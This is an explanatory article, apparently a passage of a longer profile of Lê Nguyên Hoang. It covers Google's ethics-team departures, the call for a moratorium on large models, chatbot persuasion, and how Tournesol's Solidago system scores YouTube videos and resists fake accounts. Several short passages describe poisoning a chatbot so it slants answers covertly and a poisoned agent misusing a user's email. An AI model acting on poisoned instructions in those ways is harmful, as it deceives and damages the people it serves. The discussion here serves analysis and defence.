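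The employees were Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the paper warned about energy use, convincing machine-made misinformation, and datasets too large to check for racist or sexist content. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He objected that it ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use, and that Google had received it only a day before its submission. He also wrote that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it wouldn't meet.

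Gebru denied that she had resigned. She tweeted that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, she said that managers had told her to retract the paper or remove the authors' names, and hadn't engaged with the six pages she wrote in reply to their criticisms. Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions and that Google refused them, but disagree about whether she then resigned or was dismissed.

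Several forum readers thought the video unfair. One called it sensationalist for saying that Gebru was fired and leaving out Google's account, and disliked its comparison of Google's responsibility for bad medical advice in search results to Boeing's for plane crashes. Another listed facts he thought a truthful discussion should include, such as Gebru's email telling colleagues to stop work on diversity documents and Google's allegation that Mitchell had shared company correspondence with outsiders. A third wanted whistleblowers to feel safe but doubted that the ethics team's founders were the right people for the job. The critics were right that viewers should have heard both sides, but they largely left unanswered Hoang's complaint that nobody outside Google could audit its models.

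Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that in January 2022 Google refused to let El Mhamdi, who worked there part-time, publish a paper that used theorems to warn of the security and privacy risks of the biggest models. Reviewers wanted substantial changes, but he refused to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned in 2023, citing in part "research censorship". The article doesn't name the paper, but the description fits the impossibility paper, which includes a complaint in a footnote that Google's approval system had long stalled it. Google's spokesman said the company continued to make responsible AI "a top priority".

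The 2023 revision calls for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models. In a better-known open letter that spring, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders asked for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set no end date for their moratorium, and their wording covers any very large model that learns mostly from varied user data, which would include YouTube's recommendation algorithm. They want regulators to presume such models illegal until developers show otherwise, just as makers of aircraft and medicines must prove their products safe.

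This is a partial reversal, since the moratorium would let research continue. But it does require governments to hold AI back, and the paper says little about how they would do so. Three of its authors, including Hoang and El Mhamdi, also listed Calicarpa, which sells machine-learning security, as an affiliation. This doesn't affect the proofs, but it is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, as the paper advises readers to do with research from large technology companies.

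### Chatbots and recommendation algorithms

Hoang returned to these themes in his first public comments on ChatGPT. In January 2023, *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT*, in Aujourd'hui en France, quoted him calling it a very effective tool for producing text, especially for people who don't care much whether the information is reliable. He also warned that people who used it to write work emails would be giving personal data to OpenAI. He has since co-written the book *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("Tomorrow, AI in command"). At Télécom Paris, he studies how attackers can poison recommendation algorithms and AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

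The rise of chatbots weakens one of his older arguments. After the language model GPT-3 was released in 2020, he told effective altruists that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommendation algorithms, and that those algorithms might remain the most sophisticated maximising systems in the world. Language models have since become the centre of AI investment. They also reach an audience of comparable size. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users.

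Large models can be very persuasive. In experiments published in 2025, a conversation with a chatbot sometimes moved people's political opinions by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. The experiments on feeds found shifts of only a few points, although the measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

The chatbots in those experiments argued openly for one side. A propagandist who poisoned a chatbot would probably want it to slant its answers covertly, and people may respond differently to that.

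Chatbots can harm people without changing their political opinions, for example by giving a false answer about a medicine. If small effects matter when they reach billions of people, this applies to chatbots as much as to YouTube.

Recommendation algorithms still have more influence than chatbots in one respect, because they put subjects in front of people who weren't looking for them and leave other subjects out, while a chatbot mostly answers questions its user has thought to ask. Feeds are therefore the greater concern if the worst harm is that nobody hears about a coming epidemic, but chatbots are if it is that a persuasive machine talks people into something.

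Language models and recommendation algorithms can work together, since a propagandist can use a language model to write a thousand posts and rely on a recommendation algorithm to spread them. The Académie des technologies' *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique* (2026) lists both recommendation algorithms and certain uses of AI among the things that amplify false and manipulative content. In 2020, Hoang had a good case that recommendation algorithms influenced more people than any other AI. That is no longer clear, because chatbots now reach over a billion people. Agents add a danger that persuasion experiments don't measure, because a poisoned agent with access to someone's email can do harm without changing anyone's mind.

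## Tournesol and democratic control of recommendation

Tournesol, French for "sunflower", is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which ones more people should see. Hoang wants it to give recommendation algorithms a better goal than capturing attention, and data that are hard to poison. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argue in *Tournesol* that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, so the first step towards safe algorithms is a large, secure collection of human judgments. They hope developers will use these judgments to train recommendation algorithms and, in the long run, language models.

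A non-profit association runs Tournesol, and Hoang is its executive director. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, the project came out of five years of discussions at EPFL. Hoang and a few friends spent a year building it in their spare time and created the association in April 2021. The code is open source, and anyone can download the public ratings.

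Hoang recruits volunteers through Science4All, and an account named le_science4all was among the early contributors. A browser extension also brings people in by showing Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page, even to people without an account. Contributors can use it to compare videos they have just watched.

### What contributors do

A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider towards the one she would recommend more widely. This comparison is required, but nine other criteria are optional: whether a video is reliable, important, thought-provoking, clear, easy for lay people, good for diversity and inclusion, relaxing, likely to encourage better habits, and safe from "backfiring", meaning that few viewers would misunderstand it.

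The team preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use stars differently. Mathematics videos may get fewer stars for reliability than sloppier videos on other subjects if their reviewers are very demanding. Some people also give only one or five stars. Comparing two videos avoids much of this, although it takes more effort and may drive some volunteers away.

### How Solidago turns comparisons into scores

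In September 2023 Tournesol adopted a new scoring system, which *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes in six steps. The first two address Sybil attacks, in which one person uses fake accounts to pose as many people.

**Trust.** Each user gets a trust score between 0 and 1. People who confirm an email address from a domain where it is hard to create accounts in bulk, such as who.int, start with full trust. Gmail addresses don't qualify. Everyone else needs other users to vouch for them. If a user with trust T vouches for k people, each of them receives

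0.8 × T / (5 + k).

A fully trusted user who vouches for one person therefore passes on 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If she vouches for five people, each gets 0.08. The 5 in the formula is there to encourage vouching, because without it, vouching for a second person would halve what the first received.

If a malicious employee of the World Health Organization vouches for fake accounts, they receive less than 0.8 in trust between them, however many there are. They can vouch for more fakes, which receive less than 0.64 between them, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … is 4, and the paper proves that a user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the total. The employee could therefore gain the weight of at most four extra trusted people, even with a million fake accounts. Accounts that only vouch for one another gain no trust. The theorem doesn't cover a hacker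 who takes over a trusted mail server and creates new addresses there.

**Voting rights.** If only trusted users counted, most volunteers would have no say, and Tournesol's users asked for a system that valued everyone's contribution. Solidago therefore raises the votes of people with little trust, but limits the total weight it adds on each video to 2 plus a tenth of the trusted total. Here is what that means for 100 users with no trust who all rate the same video publicly:

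| Fully trusted raters | Total votes of the 100 untrusted users | Vote of each untrusted user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.12 |

Untrusted accounts can still outvote trusted ones on a video that fewer than three fully trusted people have rated. Contributors may keep a rating private, for example if it concerns their employer, but private ratings count half as much because outsiders can't audit them.

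**Each user's preferences.** Solidago next converts each person's comparisons into scores, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. The original model gives every video v a hidden score θᵥ and assumes that the probability of preferring v to another video w is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵥ − θ_w)).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. The program finds the scores that best fit the user's answers. If she prefers A to B and B to C, A scores higher than C even though she never compared the two.

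The original model only handles wins and losses. In Tournesol's 2021 version, leaving the slider in the middle had the same effect as not answering, even though it means the two videos are about equally good. Solidago's version takes answers from −10 to 10 and treats a middle answer as evidence that the scores are close. With Tournesol's settings, a single answer of 5 puts the preferred video about 1.7 points ahead, and an answer of 10 puts it 10 points ahead. The program also estimates how uncertain each score is, and uncertain scores count for less in later steps.

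Some people still use more of the slider's range than others. Among the early contributors, one stayed near the middle while le_science4all went to the extremes, though they had rated similar videos. Solidago puts users on a common scale by comparing pairs of videos that two users have both scored. If one user's scores are typically three times as far apart as the other's, it can rescale the scores to match. Up to 100 of the most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1 set the scale, and Solidago fits everyone else's scores to it.

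It then shifts the scores so that about 15% of them fall below zero, the score of a video that nobody has rated. Contributors mostly rate videos they like, so the team assumes that only 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one on YouTube.

To combine the scores for a video, Solidago takes roughly the 20th percentile, weighted by voting rights, rather than the median. With many raters, a video that half of them score at 2 and half at −2 ends up close to −2, while one that everyone scores at 1 ends up close to 1. This favours videos that almost nobody objects to. The formula also pulls results towards zero, so one full vote can move a video's score by at most 0.1.

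**Display.** Finally, the program converts the combined score x into a number between −100 and 100:

100x / √(1 + x²).

Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20. Two full votes can raise a video's score to 19.6 at most, so a video needs at least three contributors. Untrusted accounts can't get a video recommended on their own, because they share at most two votes. But if one dishonest, fully trusted user joins them, the group has up to 3.1 votes and can raise the score to about 30, which may be enough to get a video recommended if nobody else has rated it.

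### Tests and users

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 videos, in which dishonest users scored videos opposite to the honest consensus. When each vote had little influence, the final scores correlated positively with the true ones even if most users were dishonest. When most users were honest, giving votes more influence made the scores more accurate. In the simulation, everyone with a trusted email address was honest, so it didn't test the insider attack. The paper offers no security guarantee for the six steps together.

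Real videos have no true score to check against. The team reports that several active users noticed a significant improvement, but it hadn't collected feedback systematically or measured whether Tournesol changes what people watch.

By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video had appeared in about 11, but the comparisons were spread very unevenly. In the early data, a few people supplied most of the ratings. In *Tournesol (English)*, a forum for users of the site, an active contributor reports having compared about 200 videos, around half of which nobody else had compared. Another post there lists a video ranked 209th of all time with ratings from 47 people.

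Tournesol is still active and updated its Firefox extension in May 2026. That extension has about 1,800 users, and the Chrome extension had over 4,000 in a listing for its February 2026 version. Together that is roughly 6,000 people, or three for every million YouTube users. At this size, Tournesol is a research project with a useful dataset and hardly any influence on what the public watches.

### Whose values?

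One reader of Hoang's 2020 appeal to effective altruists suspected that an "aligned" YouTube would be one that shared their own values. Socialists, libertarians or conservatives could equally say that an aligned algorithm would introduce people to their ideas, and the average meat-eater probably doesn't want to see videos about animal suffering.

On Tournesol, a community decides which videos should be recommended. YouTube has to rank videos somehow, and any ranking favours some values over others. With Tournesol, people can at least see the rules and take part, and a critic can download the public data and recalculate the scores with, say, the median instead of the 20th percentile. This is a good reply to the charge that a few engineers impose their values in secret. Whether the scores represent anyone besides the contributors depends on who contributes.

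In 2021 Hoang and colleagues expected young, male and tech-savvy people to be overrepresented among the contributors, and in 2024 they still suspected large biases. Recruiting through a French channel that shows equations in its videos probably makes this worse, since its viewers are likely to favour the kind of science video they already watch. The 20th percentile offers little protection, because people with similar tastes will easily agree.

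The email rule is a sensible protection against fake accounts, but it also adds a bias towards people at universities and large organisations, for reasons unrelated to their judgment. Trusted domains include those of EPFL, Reporters Without Borders and the WHO. A nurse with a Gmail address would need vouches from eight fully trusted users who had vouched for nobody else to get the same trust as an EPFL student.

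The team has considered giving extra votes to members of underrepresented groups, but a manipulator could then gain votes by pretending to belong to one. It has also considered giving experts more votes on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, which might make the scores more accurate but less democratic. The 2021 paper describes Tournesol's ambition as empowering "intermediate bodies", including lawmakers, journalists, teachers and health officials, which is quite different from one person, one vote.

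Comparisons also seem unlikely to capture volition, meaning what people would want on reflection. Comparing two videos takes more thought than clicking on one, but the main criterion is what other people should see. Someone may believe that everyone should watch a lecture on pensions and, even after long reflection, not want to watch it herself. Her answer is closer to a vote on the public interest. Many answers will also be hasty, as the team admits. It began recording response times and slider movements to learn which judgments were more considered, but in 2024 it still listed separating these from hasty ones as future work.

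### Other ways for a community to choose

Community Notes, which began in 2021 on Twitter (now X), lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts and vote on which notes everyone should see. X shows a note when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Tournesol's low percentile has a similar purpose, but it doesn't check whether the people who agree on a video usually disagree. X's rule is better for a community as uniform as Tournesol's probably is.

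Community Notes also has a far larger audience, because X shows the notes on the posts themselves. But Hoang and colleagues cite research finding that notes arrived too slowly to reduce engagement with misinformation, and a press report that coordinated groups had infiltrated the system. Speed matters less for Tournesol, since a good lecture is still worth recommending a month later.

A community can also recommend videos without claiming to speak for the public. *Agacé par les recommandations de YouTube, Andrej Karpathy a codé son propre* (Cadot, 2026) describes HackerTube, a site that shows only videos recommended by users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had the AI model Claude build it in a weekend. Hacker News users don't need to represent the public, because people who dislike their recommendations can go elsewhere. The same would be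 true of Tournesol if it served only its own users, but its founders want to change what billions of people see.

### From volunteers to YouTube

That would take the cooperation of the platforms, or laws that compel them. Hoang and Fourquet (2024) make the case to the general public in *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms"). They call algorithms' control of attention the civilisational issue of the century, and say in the book's subtitle that a democratic digital transition is possible. The philosopher Alombert (2024) similarly argues that the state should limit the platforms' power before it tries to control how citizens use them, in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, a note for France's national digital council.

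Regulators have begun to act on the design of feeds. Hoang's *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators* discusses the European Commission's action against TikTok in February 2026 over features it considered addictive, and a California lawsuit that accused Meta and YouTube of engineering addiction. Such cases may force a company to drop a harmful feature, but they don't determine what it should recommend instead.

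In *Should YouTube make recommendations for the climate?*, Gibert, Hoang and Lambrecht argue that YouTube should devote a modest share of its recommendations, for example 2%, to helping with the climate crisis. They compare the algorithm to a librarian, who has to choose which books to display and is responsible for that choice. They also argue that YouTube has a duty to moderate content and make amends for harm, and that with two billion users, even a small change could do a lot of good.

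Google attributes somewhat more than half of viewing to recommendations, so 2% of recommendations would account for about 1% of all viewing if people watched these videos as readily as others. That would be an enormous total, ten million hours a day, but only about 18 seconds per user. The experiments on feeds give little reason to expect 18 seconds a day to change anyone's opinions much.

The paper considers worries about manipulation, freedom of expression and a slippery slope, and concludes that none seriously undermines the proposal. The first two seem manageable if YouTube announces the policy and removes nothing. The slippery slope is harder to dismiss. Campaigners against malaria, factory farming or abortion could each ask for 2% as well, and 25 such causes would fill half of everyone's recommendations. Someone would have to choose among them, and in this case three academics, rather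 than a community, chose the climate.

Tournesol could in principle make that choice, or at least decide which climate videos deserve the 2%. Stuff's *online algorithm could help save the planet* (2025) says that better use of attention could advance climate action "across the political spectrum". But when the Solidago team varied the percentile used to combine scores for 484 videos with many ratings, the videos that lost the most places were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat. Meat is a major source of greenhouse gases, so a rule that favours consensus could hold back some of the videos that matter most for the climate. Hoang would then have to decide whether to accept the community's verdict or overrule it for the sake of the climate.
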